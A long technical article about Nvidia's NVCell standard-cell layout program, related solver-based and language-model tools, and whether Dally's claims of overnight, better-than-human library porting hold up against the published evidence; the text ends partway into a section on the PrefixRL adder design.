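| Version | Cells fully connected | Clean cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original NVCell | 14 | 0 |
| With the PDA metric | 50 | 26 |
| With the lattice graph network as well | 87 | 60 |
| With pins chosen by the router as well | 93 | 82 |

The last change made only six more cells routable but 22 more clean, so it mainly helped the router and the repair agent satisfy the design rules. The table can't show how much each change would achieve by itself. For example, adding the network's score more than doubled the number of clean cells, even though that score correlates with failure only slightly better than the PDA score does.

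Of the 82 clean layouts, 26 were wider than the versions that people had drawn, 35 were the same width and 21 were narrower. Across the library of more than 1,000 single-row cells, 98.9% came out clean, 13.9% were smaller than the human versions and 4.3% were larger. In *Optimal Transistor-Level Layout of Single- and Multi-Row Cells for 2nm and Beyond*, Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues list NVCell 2 among the methods that may give suboptimal layouts. They have a competing program, but Nvidia's own count of wider cells supports their claim.

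The lattice graph network also made placement 4.33 times slower on average. It takes about half a second to evaluate a placement, which is over 1,000 times faster than routing it, but NVCell 2 runs the network after every change in the annealing, whereas NVCell ran its simpler network only in the last steps.

### Grouping transistors before placing them

A year later, Ho, Chandna and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems in *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation* by running a neural network before annealing starts. The network clusters transistors that should stay close together, so the placer has far fewer arrangements worth trying.

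The network is a transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, with transistors in place of words. It represents each transistor as a list of 128 numbers and updates the list using information from all the others. How much transistor v draws on transistor u depends on this score:

a(v, u) = (h_v W_Q) · (h_u W_K) / √128 + b₁ + b₂

Here h_v and h_u are the two lists, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the network learns. Those parts are standard, but Ho and colleagues added b₁, a learned number that depends on how many steps apart the transistors are in the circuit, and b₂, which depends on whether the transistors could share silicon or line up vertically.

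They trained the network on 250 clean layouts from the 5 nm library. Training makes the lists of two transistors similar if the transistors are neighbours in a clean layout, and dissimilar if they are a random pair. This lets the network learn which transistors tend to sit side by side in working layouts.

The program forms the clusters by combining these preferences with the circuit's wiring, using a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. For each transistor, it models a random walk through the circuit. At each step, the walk either follows a connection or jumps to one of the network's preferred neighbours, with roughly equal probability. Transistors whose walks tend to end up in the same places go into the same cluster. On the training layouts, these clusters scored 0.63 for how well they matched the real arrangement, on a scale where 1 is best. Clusters made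 from the network's preferences alone scored 0.42, and those made from the circuit's connections alone scored 0.22.

During annealing, the program draws a box around each cluster and counts the transistors inside it that belong to other clusters. If cluster 1's box contains two transistors from cluster 2 and one from cluster 3, its penalty is 3. The placement cost includes the sum of these penalties, along with width and wire length. Counting is much quicker than running a neural network after every change. On cells with more than 80 transistors, the new method was on average 12.7 times faster than NVCell 2.

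All 94 hard cells now had clean layouts. Compared with the human versions, 28 were narrower, 55 were the same width and 11 were wider, and the average width was just under 1% smaller. The results for the 35 cells that were new to the network are better evidence, because its training data presumably included clean layouts of the other 59.

The slides that Ho and colleagues presented with the 2024 paper give the results for whole libraries, including two at 3 nm:

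| Version | Library | Cells | Clean | Narrower | Same width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell | 5 nm | 1,078 | 91.2% | 11.8% | 77.6% | 1.8% |
| NVCell 2 | 5 nm | 1,078 | 98.8% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 4.3% |
| With clustering | 5 nm | 1,078 | 100% | 14.5% | 83.3% | 2.2% |
| With clustering | 3 nm, 5 tracks | 938 | 100% | 11.4% | 81.7% | 4.4% |
| With clustering | 3 nm, 4 tracks | 458 | 100% | 7.2% | 92.4% | 0.4% |

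Some rows don't add up exactly, and the figures for NVCell 2 differ slightly from those in the 2023 paper. The abstract of the 2024 paper describes the 5 nm result as "14.5% smaller cell width", but 14.5% is the share of cells that were narrower.

The 3 nm results matter most for porting, because Nvidia's researchers did not retrain the clustering network for the new process. Its training on 5 nm layouts was still useful for identifying which transistors belong together. The slides don't include run times for 3 nm or say how much work it took to adapt the rest of NVCell to the new rules.

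The 2024 paper also contains the first published measurements of the electrical performance of NVCell's cells. For eight flip-flops, Ho and colleagues found that the generated layouts improved on the human ones by up to 7% in performance, 8% in power and 4% in area. The slides give higher maximums of 8% for delay, 12% for power and 14.29% for area. Neither source gives averages, so a typical cell may have gained much less.

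### A language model that proposes clusters

The clustering network must be trained on clean layouts, which are scarce when a process is new. In June 2024, Ho and Ren tried using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model, to improve the clusters. They gave it the circuit, the current clusters, the current layout and some advice from experienced designers.

The model works in a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". It writes down what it intends to try, calls a software tool, reads the result and plans its next step, for up to 15 rounds. One tool lists the transistors attached to a given net, and another saves a new set of clusters and returns a score. In one example, the model began with a net that had many connections and lay next to a gap in the layout. It looked for a grouping that would let the transistors there share silicon and close the gap. NVCell still does the placement and routing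 after the model chooses its clusters.

Laying out a cell in every round would take too long, so the score is only a rough guide. For each cluster, it is the number of places where transistors could share silicon plus the number of pairs that could share a vertical gate strip, divided by the number of transistors. If the whole NAND gate is one cluster, its transistors could share silicon in three places: output Y, the power supply and the middle of the NMOS chain. They could also share two gate strips, A and B, so the score is (3 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. This is too high, because the two PMOS transistors meet at only one point and can share either Y or power there, but not both.

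Ho and Ren tested the method on 17 latches and flip-flops at 2 nm, starting from clusters made by two versions of the transformer. For comparison, they searched for clusters with simulated annealing, using the same tools and score.

| Source of the starting clusters | Clean at the start | Clean after annealing | Clean after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on 124 layouts at 2 nm | 13 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
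| Transformer trained on 512 layouts at 5 nm | 16 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

Annealing made the results worse, presumably because it optimized only the rough score. The language model could also use the layout and the designers' advice. It had ten runs per cell, and Ho and Ren don't report how many annealing had. The table also suggests that a larger set of layouts from an older process can be more useful than a small set from the new one.

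The largest reduction in area was 19.4%, for a cell that shrank from 31 columns to 25. But the other transformer's clusters had already led to a 26-column layout of the same cell, so the language model saved only one column over the better starting layout. Compared with the better starting layout for each cell, the model narrowed seven of the 16 cells that had a clean layout to begin with, by at most 12.5%. The average reduction was between 4% and 5% from either set of starting layouts. All of these comparisons are with Nvidia's earlier software, as the experiment included no human-drawn cells.

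### Writing the rule checker

NVCell also needs a new simplified rule checker for each process. The commercial checker is too slow to use during the search, taking 215 seconds to check a cell with 22 transistors, while the simplified one takes 0.05 seconds. Experienced engineers usually need several weeks to write the simplified checker. *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used language models for this job too.

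Their system uses two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One interprets the manufacturer's description of a rule, including its drawings, and the other writes a short Python program to check it. The system then runs the program on 207 cell layouts and compares the output with reports from the commercial checker. If the program misses violations or raises false alarms, the system sends examples back to the models, which try again.

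The examples matter because the written rules can be incomplete. One rule required a minimum gap between pieces of metal on M0, but the commercial checker also flagged metal too close to the edge of the cell. The models had to infer this extra condition from the layouts.

Chang and colleagues tested the system on seven rules for a process below 3 nm, which covered all the main types of violation that NVCell's router accounts for. It matched the commercial checker on every rule, taking an average of three and a half minutes for each. Code that GPT-4o wrote without the tools and feedback scored 0.631 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. However, the final score was based on the same 207 layouts that the system had used to correct its mistakes. A separate set would have been a better test of whether the programs work on new layouts.

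### Is there an NVCell 3?

Nvidia has published no paper on an NVCell 3. The only public reference to one is Dally's remark, quoted by PC Gamer, that the company is up to "NVCell 2 or 3". Ho's publication list on the NVIDIA Research page *Chia-Tung (Mark) Ho* has nothing newer on cell layout than the 2024 language model paper. *Marco* (Ho, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework for Nvidia's chip design agents, but its cell layout results are the 2024 ones. Nvidia presented NVCell 2 and the clustering method at earlier meetings of the International Symposium on Physical Design. Ho chaired the cell design session there in March 2026, but none of its four talks came from Nvidia (ISPD, 2026). The company may have newer versions that it hasn't described in public.

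Nvidia has also not published a paper on laying out cells that span more than one row. All the library results above are for single-row cells, and the slides for NVCell 2 list taller cells as future work. The published program's placement format cannot describe a cell with two rows of each kind of transistor. This gap is becoming more important. According to Hougardy and colleagues, designers are increasingly using multi-row cells because a single-row cell at 2 nm has only four signal tracks.

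## Do other methods do the job as well, and what must people still supply?

NVCell tries a layout, checks it and looks for a better one. The main alternative is to write all the requirements for a legal layout as equations or logical conditions and give them to a solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best solution to such problems. Groups at the University of Bonn and the University of California San Diego have developed much of this approach. Chia-Tung Ho, who led the work on NVCell 2, had worked on the San Diego group's program as a doctoral student.

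### Rules as forbidden patterns

The solver chooses values for a large number of variables, most of them 0 or 1. Some record whether a wire runs between two neighbouring grid points, and others record whether a wire ends at a given point. Suppose a rule requires each wire on a track to start at least three columns after the previous one ends. Let R₃ be 1 if a wire has its right-hand end in column 3, and let L₅ be 1 if a wire has its left-hand end in column 5. These can't both be 1, so (R₃, L₅) is a forbidden pattern, and the solver receives this inequality:

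R₃ + L₅ ≤ 1

A second inequality, R₃ + L₄ ≤ 1, covers column 4. In the NAND gate, the two inequalities would stop the wire for Y from ending in column 3 if the metal for pin A started in column 4 or 5. The program generates the same inequalities for every column and track.

In AutoDRI, Chen and colleagues write every rule this way. If a pattern has t conditions, their sum must be at most t − 1, so they can't all hold at once. One rule forbids wires on neighbouring tracks from running side by side for too short a distance. Each pattern for this rule has four conditions: the shared stretch starts at one point, it ends at another, and the metal on each of the two tracks is unbroken between those points. The rule needs four patterns because either wire can start the stretch and either can end it.

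Other equations make sure the wires connect the right terminals. They treat each net as a flow that leaves one terminal and must reach the others. At every point in between, as much must flow out as flows in, and two nets can't use the same point.

*SP&R* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) also treats the transistors' positions as variables. A grid point can act as a transistor's terminal only if the solver has put the transistor there, so one search settles both placement and wiring. The solver can move a transistor to make room for a wire, and it doesn't need a separate prediction of whether a placement can be routed. When Lee and colleagues compared this with placing first and routing afterwards, 15 of 122 cells improved by more than 10% in either wire resistance or their use of the second metal layer.

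### What a proof costs

If the rules are complete and correctly encoded, every layout from the solver obeys them. The solver can also prove that a layout is the best possible. It tracks the best score it has found and a lower bound that no layout can beat, and stops when the two are equal. NVCell's annealing has no such bound, so it can't show whether a narrower layout exists.

The difficulty is the number of possible layouts. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of ways to arrange N transistors in two rows, with M positions in each row, grows like this:

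(M! / (M − N/2)!)²

A NAND gate with two transistors and two positions in each row has 4 possible arrangements, while a flip-flop with 24 transistors and 14 positions per row has about 1.9 × 10²¹. A solver can rule out huge groups of arrangements at once, but the work still grows quickly as cells get larger.

The Bonn group's program, later known as BonnCell, showed in 2017 that exact methods could be useful in industry. *Automatic Cell Layout in the 7nm Era*, by Cremer, Hougardy and colleagues, reported that a leading chip manufacturer was using it to design 7 nm cells, and that a complex cell could take a person several days. The program placed the transistors first, abandoning any partial placement that could not beat the best one so far, and then used a solver to route all the nets together. The final wiring took less than three minutes for nine of the 11 test cells. The slowest cell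 took 33 minutes and had only eight transistors, but it was 44 tracks wide, so the number of transistors is only a rough guide to difficulty.

With SP&R, Lee and colleagues laid out all 183 cells of a library for ASAP7, the imaginary 7 nm process. Their layouts were on average 0.1 columns narrower than the library's existing ones. The largest cell they tried, a 36-transistor flip-flop from another library, took 1.7 hours. For large flip-flops, people had to divide the circuit into functional groups and specify the order of the groups.

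The San Diego group's current program, CPCell, finds its own groups. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration*, tested it on a desktop processor with a research process kit. These are their fastest successful runs for the larger cells:

| Cell | Transistors | Run time | Stopped early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 24 | 106 seconds | No |
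| Flip-flop with reset | 28 | 1.8 hours | No |
| Stronger flip-flop | 32 | 17 minutes | No |
| Still stronger flip-flop | 34 | 19.5 hours | No |
| Two-bit flip-flop | 44 | 4.4 hours | Yes, within 1% of the bound |
| Large buffer | 48 | 9 minutes | Yes, within 0.5% of the bound |

The buffer is easy for its size because many of its transistors are identical, and CPCell doesn't try them in different orders. Without early stopping, the two largest cells were unfinished after almost 42 hours. Proving that a layout is the best can take a solver longer than finding it. In one run on the 24-transistor flip-flop, before Cheng and colleagues sped up the search, the solver found its best layout within 672 seconds and then took another 13,062 seconds to complete the proof.

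Grouping transistors can also rule out legal layouts in CPCell, where the groups are strict requirements. In Nvidia's version they only affect the score. When Cheng and colleagues allowed groups of up to four transistors in the 28-transistor flip-flop, the solver found that no legal layout existed. With groups of two, it found the same layout as without groups. The 44-transistor cell had no completed run without groups for comparison, so the proof covers only layouts that keep the groups together.

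For small and medium-sized cells, a solver can do the same job as NVCell and provide a guarantee that NVCell can't. Nvidia's published results extend to larger cells, with clean layouts for cells of up to 114 transistors. The two sets of results come from different processes and different cells, and Cheng and colleagues compared CPCell with three other academic programs but not with NVCell.

### Choosing the circuit before laying it out

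NVCell takes the list of transistors and connections as given, but transistors can often be connected in more than one way to compute the same function. Engineers call the arrangement of connections the circuit's topology. In the NAND gate, the NMOS transistor for A could be above or below the one for B in the chain from Y to ground. The choice hardly matters there, but in a bigger cell the topology can determine whether neighbouring transistors can share silicon or need a gap between them.

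SO3-Cell, another solver-based program, searches the possible topologies as well as the layouts. The search took almost ten hours for one cell with 12 transistors in its basic circuit. In *TOPCELL*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), including Ho and Ren of Nvidia, replaced the search with a language model.

The model picks one net in the circuit, called the pivot. A conventional algorithm then exchanges the parts of the circuit on either side of the pivot. The algorithm allows only exchanges that preserve the cell's function, so a bad choice of pivot can harm only the layout.

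To make training data, Song and colleagues generated up to 100 topologies for each of the 254 non-constant logical functions of three inputs. They ran the resulting 7,918 circuits through NVCell 2 for a 2 nm process, and 2,039 were unroutable. Running NVCell 2 after every suggestion would have made training too slow, so they trained a graph neural network on these results to predict routability and used its score as the reward.

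They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning on part of the unroutable set. For each circuit, the model suggests several pivots, and each suggestion gets an advantage A based on its reward R:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that circuit, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four suggestions score 2, 0, 0 and −2, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first suggestion more likely and the last less likely. Nobody has to label the correct pivot, which is useful because several may work.

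Song and colleagues tested the models on unroutable circuits, all with at least 16 transistors:

| Model that chose the pivot | Circuits that NVCell 2 could then route |
|---|---|
| TOPCELL, 7 billion parameters | 77.3% |
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| Best of the other general models (Qwen3-8B) | 59.1% |

The general models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 48% and 59%, with little relation to their size. They may have been choosing pivots more or less at random, but Song and colleagues don't report a random baseline. Their training did add something, since imitating the predictor's highest-scoring pivots reached only 57%.

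TOPCELL was also tested inside SO3-Cell on ten 7 nm cells, without retraining. The average speed-up was 85.91 times, but one cell with a speed-up of 562 times accounts for most of that, and the median was about 17. Nine of the layouts were about as good as before. In the tenth, the score that SO3-Cell tries to minimise rose from 53 to 85.

### Translating the rule book

Before any of these programs can work on a new node, someone has to give it the node's rules. Manufacturers publish them in two forms, a written description and a script for a commercial checker. *Rule2DRC (2026)*, a benchmark with 1,000 tasks and 13,921 test layouts, treats writing such scripts as a major bottleneck. A solver needs conditions it can apply while the positions of the wires are still undecided, so it can't use the finished script, which finds violations in a completed drawing.

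Chen and colleagues built AutoDRI to write these conditions for CPCell. It uses several language model agents:

1. The Translator reads a written rule and lists the forbidden patterns.
2. The Teacher compares the list with one that a person has written for the same rule, and turns the differences into general tips for the Translator. The rule about wires running side by side was the only worked example the system needed.
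3. The Coder converts the patterns into code for the solver.
4. The Verifier examines the errors when CPCell lays out cells with the new code. If the patterns fail to forbid a violation, another agent corrects them. If the patterns are right, the Coder has to fix the code.

The test used 11 rules, seven from a research process kit and four adapted from commercial 7 nm specifications. Chen and colleagues ran each rule three times with each model. A run counted as correct only if all 41 test cells, with 2 to 28 transistors each, obeyed the rule and passed the LVS check.

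| Method | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation into solver code | 14 of 33 | 10 of 33 |
| Forbidden patterns, one attempt | 25 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Forbidden patterns with the full set of agents | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 |

More than half of the improvement came from the human-designed patterns, and the rest from the agents' feedback. Direct translation failed every time on the four rules about coloured cuts. GPT-5.4's only failure with the full system was on the rule used as the worked example.

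People were still needed for the cut rules. CPCell originally had no variables for cuts, so no combination of its existing conditions could express a rule about them. Chen and colleagues had to work out how to represent a cut and its colour before the agents could use the idea. After that, none of the 41 cells broke a design rule, either under a process with separately printed wires or under one that used cuts on the lowest metal layer. AutoDRI can therefore handle a new rule about familiar shapes mostly by itself, but a person has to add a way to represent a new kind of shape.

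A solver's guarantee covers only the rules it has been given. Chen and colleagues built an image encoder of about 52,600 cells using cells from the unmodified CPCell, which did not include all the rules. The checker found 168,410 violations in the cells' metal. With AutoDRI's cells, it found none, and the encoder's area was almost unchanged.

The agents worked from short written descriptions. A manufacturer's manual also relies on diagrams, which Chen and colleagues leave for future work.

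### What NVCell needs for a new process

Chen and colleagues argue that existing layout programs are tied too closely to one process, so moving them to another takes a lot of work. Some of their reasons apply mainly to universities. Manufacturers often conceal important parameters from outside developers, who must guess what a rule is for, and by the time an academic program supports a node, companies have already done the work by hand. As a customer, Nvidia gets the process design kit directly.

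People must also encode the design rules for NVCell, though in an easier form. The repair agent that Ren and colleagues trained needs only a checker, which is ordinary code. Chang and colleagues describe a version written as a Python function, which takes the grid position, layer and net of each piece of metal and returns the pieces that conflict. To check the spacing rule above, it only has to compare positions in a finished layout. The placement score and the maze router also depend on the rules.

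Chang and colleagues' language models wrote such checks in minutes, but only after a good deal of preparation. NVCell generated the example layouts by running on the new process with the repair step switched off, so someone must already have set up its grid for that process, including the layers and tracks. The experiment also needed a working commercial checker to label the violations and a way to convert the checker's reports into grid positions.

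This setup amounts to a template that fixes the cells' height, the positions of the power rails and tracks, and the layers available for wiring. A program also has to convert each grid layout into real shapes with the right dimensions. Sticks did this in the 2021 version of NVCell. Nvidia hasn't published how long it takes to prepare a template and converter for a new node.

The template can change in ways that a list of rules doesn't capture. In older processes, the vertical M1 wires had the same spacing as the transistor gates, so one set of columns worked for both. Newer processes can pack the wires more tightly, for example with three wires for every two gates. A cell seven gate columns wide then has ten usable M1 columns instead of six. At that ratio, a cell's wires may line up with the chip's grid in only some positions, so the library needs a second version of many cells with the wires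 shifted sideways. Judging from NVCell's published versions, Cheng and colleagues list it among the programs that don't support arbitrary ratios between wire and gate spacing.

These decisions can matter more than the quality of individual layouts. Cheng and colleagues built one image encoder from cells with the 3:2 ratio, including the shifted versions, and another from cells with the 1:1 ratio. At a target of 0.2 nanoseconds per clock cycle, the 3:2 design was 17% smaller. The manufacturer and the library's designers have to choose the ratio before NVCell can lay out any cells.

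## Does the published evidence support "overnight" and "better than human"?

Nvidia's papers support part of what Dally said. For cells one row tall, NVCell's layouts are almost always at least as narrow as the ones people drew. The papers report very little about power and delay, and they give no run time for a whole library. One night is plausible if the program works on many cells at once, but the published versions all ran on CPUs, not a GPU.

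### How Nvidia's account changed

Dally gave a keynote on AI in chip design at the Design Automation Conference in December 2021, the same week his colleagues presented NVCell there. According to *Silicon Express Lanes*, NVIDIA's own report of the talk, the program turned months of work for a ten-person team into an automated process that took a couple of days. The engineers could then concentrate on a few difficult cells that still needed hand design.

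Dally gave more figures in a talk at GTC in 2022, which Wccftech covered on 21 April in *NVIDIA Is Making Next-Gen GPUs ‘Better Than Human’ Thanks To AI*. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that about ten people used to spend "the better part of a year" on a port, and that "a couple of GPUs running for a few days" could now do it. NVCell completed 92% of the library, and people did the rest. According to Tom's Hardware, Dally said the 92% had no design rule or electrical rule errors. His slides from August 2023 list NVCell and PrefixRL, a program that designs adders, as examples of "super-human design and productivity".

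| | December 2021 | Spring 2022 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed before | 10 | about 10 | 8 |
| Time needed before | months | most of a year | about 10 months |
| Time with NVCell | a couple of days | a few days | overnight |
| Hardware | not stated | a couple of GPUs | one GPU |
| Cells left for people | a few | 8% | not mentioned |
| Comparison with human cells | no figure | 12% smaller | as good or better in size, power and delay |

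The estimate of human labour hardly changed. Ten people working for eight to ten months is 80 to 100 person-months, so the latest version's baseline of 80 is not inflated. Computing time fell a lot, from 144 GPU-hours in 2022, if "a couple" means two GPUs and "a few" means three days, to 12 for a 12-hour night on one GPU.

Nvidia hasn't explained this twelvefold reduction. It also hasn't said which process or version of NVCell the 2026 figures describe, or whether people still have to finish some cells. Dally may have stopped mentioning the leftover cells because there are none, or because he was giving a short answer on stage.

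The 2022 percentages are easier to trace. They are close to the figures Ho and colleagues later reported for the original NVCell at 5 nm (91.2% clean and 11.8% narrower), and Dally's example in the talk was a move from 7 nm to 5 nm.

### Is one night enough time?

At 160 working hours a month, 80 person-months is 12,800 hours, or 4.3 hours per cell for a library of 3,000 cells and 5.1 hours for one of 2,500. A 12-hour night has 43,200 seconds, which allows an average of 14 to 17 seconds per cell.

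The only published run times for ordinary cells come from Ren and colleagues in 2021. Most were between a few seconds and a few minutes, and they gave no average. If the average was two minutes and the program worked on one cell at a time, 2,500 to 3,000 cells would take 83 to 100 hours, or about four days, which fits what Dally said in 2022. Finishing in 12 hours would require a program seven or eight times faster.

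The average could easily have been higher, because a few slow cells add a lot of time. If 5% of the cells took an hour each, they alone would need 125 to 150 hours. The difficult cells were slow in 2023. Ho and colleagues' network took half a second per placement and was over 1,000 times faster than routing, so routing one placement must have taken more than eight minutes.

Those figures are for one attempt, but NVCell 2 makes many attempts when it searches for good weights. Ten attempts would take roughly ten times as long as one, unless they ran in parallel. Nvidia hasn't said whether the overnight run includes this search. If it doesn't, the overnight cells may be worse than the ones in the papers.

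Laying out cells in parallel is the simplest way to save time, since no cell's layout depends on another's. A computer that works on 100 cells at once can spend an average of 24 to 29 minutes on each and still finish in 12 hours. A cell that takes two hours can also finish overnight if the program starts it early enough.

Faster code would also help. Ho and colleagues were still using Python and Perl in 2024, three years after the original team predicted that switching to C++ would make the code much faster. Their clustering method was 12.7 times faster than NVCell 2 on large cells, but this overstates the progress since 2021 because NVCell 2's network had made placement 4.33 times slower. The gain over placement without the network may be closer to threefold, though this is a rough estimate because the two averages cover different cells.

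The GPU is harder to explain. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, Nvidia's researchers ran NVCell on servers with Intel Xeon processors, and the 2021 paper mentions a GPU only for training. "Overnight on one GPU" must refer to an unpublished version, or to a system in which the GPU runs the neural networks while ordinary processors handle much of the computation. Annealing and maze routing proceed step by step, so a GPU would barely speed up a single search, but it could run thousands of searches at once if Nvidia rewrote the program to do so.

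The rule checker would need similar treatment. The simplified checker that Nvidia's researchers described in 2024 took 0.05 seconds for a cell with 22 transistors. In 14 to 17 seconds it could do about 290 to 350 checks, one after another. That isn't many for a program that repairs a whole population of wirings and has to recount the violations after every piece of metal it adds.

Nvidia has achieved speed-ups of this size in related software. It says DREAMPlace, a program that positions whole cells on a chip, can place a block of 10 million cells on GPUs in as little as five minutes instead of nearly four hours. A similar gain for NVCell would be more than enough. On the published evidence, porting a library overnight on a group of servers is quite believable, but doing it on one GPU depends on engineering that Nvidia hasn't described.

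### How many cells would be left for people?

Applying the published failure rates to Dally's 2,500 to 3,000 cells gives a rough estimate of how many would be left for people. The 8% in his 2022 talk would leave 200 to 240, and NVCell 2's 1.1% would leave 28 to 33. The 2024 version had no failures in its tests.

The remaining cells would take a larger share of the labour than their number suggests, because the program fails on the hardest ones. The Bonn group reported in 2017 that a complex cell could take a person several days. At three eight-hour days each, the 200 to 240 cells left at 92% would need 30 to 36 person-months, or up to 45% of the original 80. The 28 to 33 cells left at 99% would need only four or five. Going from 92% to 99% may therefore have saved around 30 person-months, though it added only about 7% of the cells.

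A perfect score on Nvidia's test doesn't necessarily mean the library is finished. The 5 nm test covered 1,078 single-row cells, 36% to 43% of the number Dally gave. The remainder probably includes multi-row cells, for which Nvidia has published no results. Dally may also have been counting several libraries together, since the two 3 nm libraries in the 2024 slides, which have different cell heights, contain 1,396 cells in total.

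A new process can also bring back problems the program had solved on the previous one. In June 2024, three months after the paper with the perfect score, Ho and Ren wrote that the best automatic layout software still had trouble producing competitive, routable layouts for complex flip-flops and latches as processes approached 2 nm.

Their solution used a language model to improve the clusters, but designers still supplied the initial layout and clusters, and could repeat the process until the result was good enough. This may have taken little of their time, but it isn't the same as leaving a program to run overnight.

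NVCell 2 failed to route about a quarter of the 2 nm circuits that Song and colleagues generated. This suggests that results from 5 nm may not carry over to 2 nm without further work, although the circuits aren't representative of a real library because they included awkward arrangements that a designer would avoid. Nvidia is still presenting research on the problem, including a talk on TOPCELL listed for July's Design Automation Conference (NVIDIA, 2026).

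### Are the cells better than the ones people drew?

The evidence on size is good. With the clustering method, 97.8% of the cells in the 5 nm library were as narrow as the human versions or narrower, so the claim "It matches or exceeds the human" is very nearly true of width, at least for single-row cells. About one cell in seven was better than the human version, meaning narrower.

The improvements are mostly modest. Ho and colleagues report that on the 94 hardest cells, the human layouts averaged 33.90 columns wide. NVCell 2 averaged 34.97, so it seems to have been slightly worse than people on these cells, though it didn't finish all of them and its average isn't strictly comparable. The later clustering method averaged 33.60, slightly better than the human layouts. For example, it laid out a latch with about 100 transistors in 56 columns instead of 58.

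Savings on this scale would not make a whole chip much smaller. If the 14.5% of cells that became narrower each shrank by 5%, and they occupied 14.5% of a chip's standard-cell area, that area would shrink by about 0.7%. The saving could be larger if the narrower cells are ones that the chip uses heavily, such as flip-flops. Nvidia also makes enough GPUs for even a small saving to be valuable.

Width also doesn't fully measure the quality of a layout. A designer may leave a cell wider than necessary to make its pins easier to reach, which can save space elsewhere on the chip. The best test would be to build the same block from both libraries and compare the results, as the Arm researchers did with their two ASAP7 libraries. Nvidia hasn't published such a comparison.

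It is also unclear who made the human layouts that NVCell was compared with. They could have come from TSMC or from Nvidia's own team. Nvidia's researchers call the comparison library "industrial", and in their 2023 slides Ho and colleagues label the 94 difficult cells "tsmc5", presumably referring to TSMC's 5 nm process.

All the published evidence on power and delay comes from the eight flip-flops in the 2024 paper, which showed gains of up to 7% in performance and 8% in power. Ho and colleagues don't explain how they chose these eight cells, which are less than 1% of the library they tested. The 7% and 8% gains may also come from different flip-flops, so possibly no single cell achieved both.

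The reported wire lengths give some indirect support for lower power. Shorter wires have less capacitance, so they generally take less energy to switch and cause less delay. The clustering method reduced total wire length in the 94 hard cells by 3.3% compared with NVCell 2. However, Ho and colleagues give no wire lengths for the human layouts.

Nvidia probably has the measurements to settle the question, because it needs to know every cell's delay and power before it can design a chip with the library. Dally may have been summarising those results. Until the company publishes them, readers mostly have to take his word for his statement about power and delay.

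### What else did the 80 person-months cover?

Dally said eight people spent ten months porting the library, but porting could include much more than drawing layouts. NVCell doesn't choose transistor sizes or measure the finished cells. If layout took half of the 80 person-months, for example, automating it completely would still leave 40.

Characterisation is a large job in itself, though software does most of it. *FusionCell* (2026), a paper on predicting cells' performance, used commercial software to measure six delay and power quantities for each of more than 19,500 layouts.

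A production library needs such measurements under many conditions. If the tables cover seven input speeds and seven output loads at three combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, each change in an input requires 147 simulations. Inputs A and B can each rise or fall, so the NAND gate has four such changes and needs 588 simulations.

Each layout also has to pass the manufacturer's official checks. In the 2024 tests of the simplified checker, the commercial checker took 215 seconds on the 22-transistor cell. At that speed, checking 2,500 to 3,000 cells one by one would take 150 to 180 hours. Checking many cells in one run would probably be much quicker, and a company can run several copies of the software at once. But the checks run on ordinary processors, so "one GPU" probably doesn't cover all the work of turning a list of transistors into a library ready for use.

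People must prepare NVCell for the new process before the overnight run can begin, and preparing the simplified checker alone used to take several weeks.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much work went into developing NVCell. The 2021 paper has three authors, the 2023 paper eight and the 2024 paper seven, though they presumably had other projects too. If the equivalent of four people had worked on it full time for five years, that would be 240 person-months, as much as three ports by hand. Nvidia has used the program on at least three process generations, so it could plausibly have saved that much work already.

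Designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, according to the notes for *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture Dally gave in Singapore. Even the full 80 person-months for the port are only about 0.2% of that, so the shorter wait for a library may be worth more to Nvidia than the labour saved.

### Does Nvidia really use it?

Dally's statements suggest that NVCell has moved from research into regular use. In 2021 he said that Nvidia had used "some of these techniques" to make its existing GPUs, but he was discussing several tools and, in Nvidia's account, didn't specify which ones. Tom's Hardware took his 2022 talk as a hint that the company had recently used NVCell to move from 7 nm to 5 nm. By 2026 he was describing the eight-person job in the past tense, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had replaced it with NVCell.

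The papers offer some support. Five of the seven authors in 2024 give their affiliation as Nvidia rather than Nvidia Research, which suggests that its product teams were involved. Ho and Ren were also using NVCell on a 2 nm library that was still in early development. But Ho and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that cell layout was "mostly by hand today" and that a library took a few months. They may have meant the industry as a whole, but they wrote this more than a year after Dally's first announcement.

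The strongest evidence in Dally's favour is the steady improvement. In 2020, Ren and colleagues produced clean layouts for just over 75% of the cells they tried, and the figure reached 100% of single-row cells in 2024. Nvidia has since had two more years to make the program faster and extend it to other cells.

NVCell would be valuable even if "overnight" leaves out weeks of preparation and some finishing by hand. When a manufacturer revises its design rules, engineers can update the checker and run the program again instead of redrawing the affected cells. They can also try several cell heights before choosing one, which would be too expensive if every attempt took eight people ten months.

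## How does reinforcement learning design an adder?

NVCell lays out circuits that people have already designed, while another Nvidia program, PrefixRL, designs the circuit itself. It decides how to arrange the logic in an adder, the circuit that adds two binary numbers, and leaves ordinary synthesis software to choose and place the cells. Dally told Dean that engineers had studied this problem since the 1950s. PC Gamer quotes Dally as saying that PrefixRL's designs are "totally bizarre" but "20 or 30% better than the human designs".

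### Why carries make addition slow

A circuit adds binary numbers the way people add on paper. It works through the columns from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column's total is too big for one digit. This is 7 + 1 in four bits:

```
carries    1 1 1
7          0 1 1 1
1          0 0 0 1
sum        1 0 0 0
```

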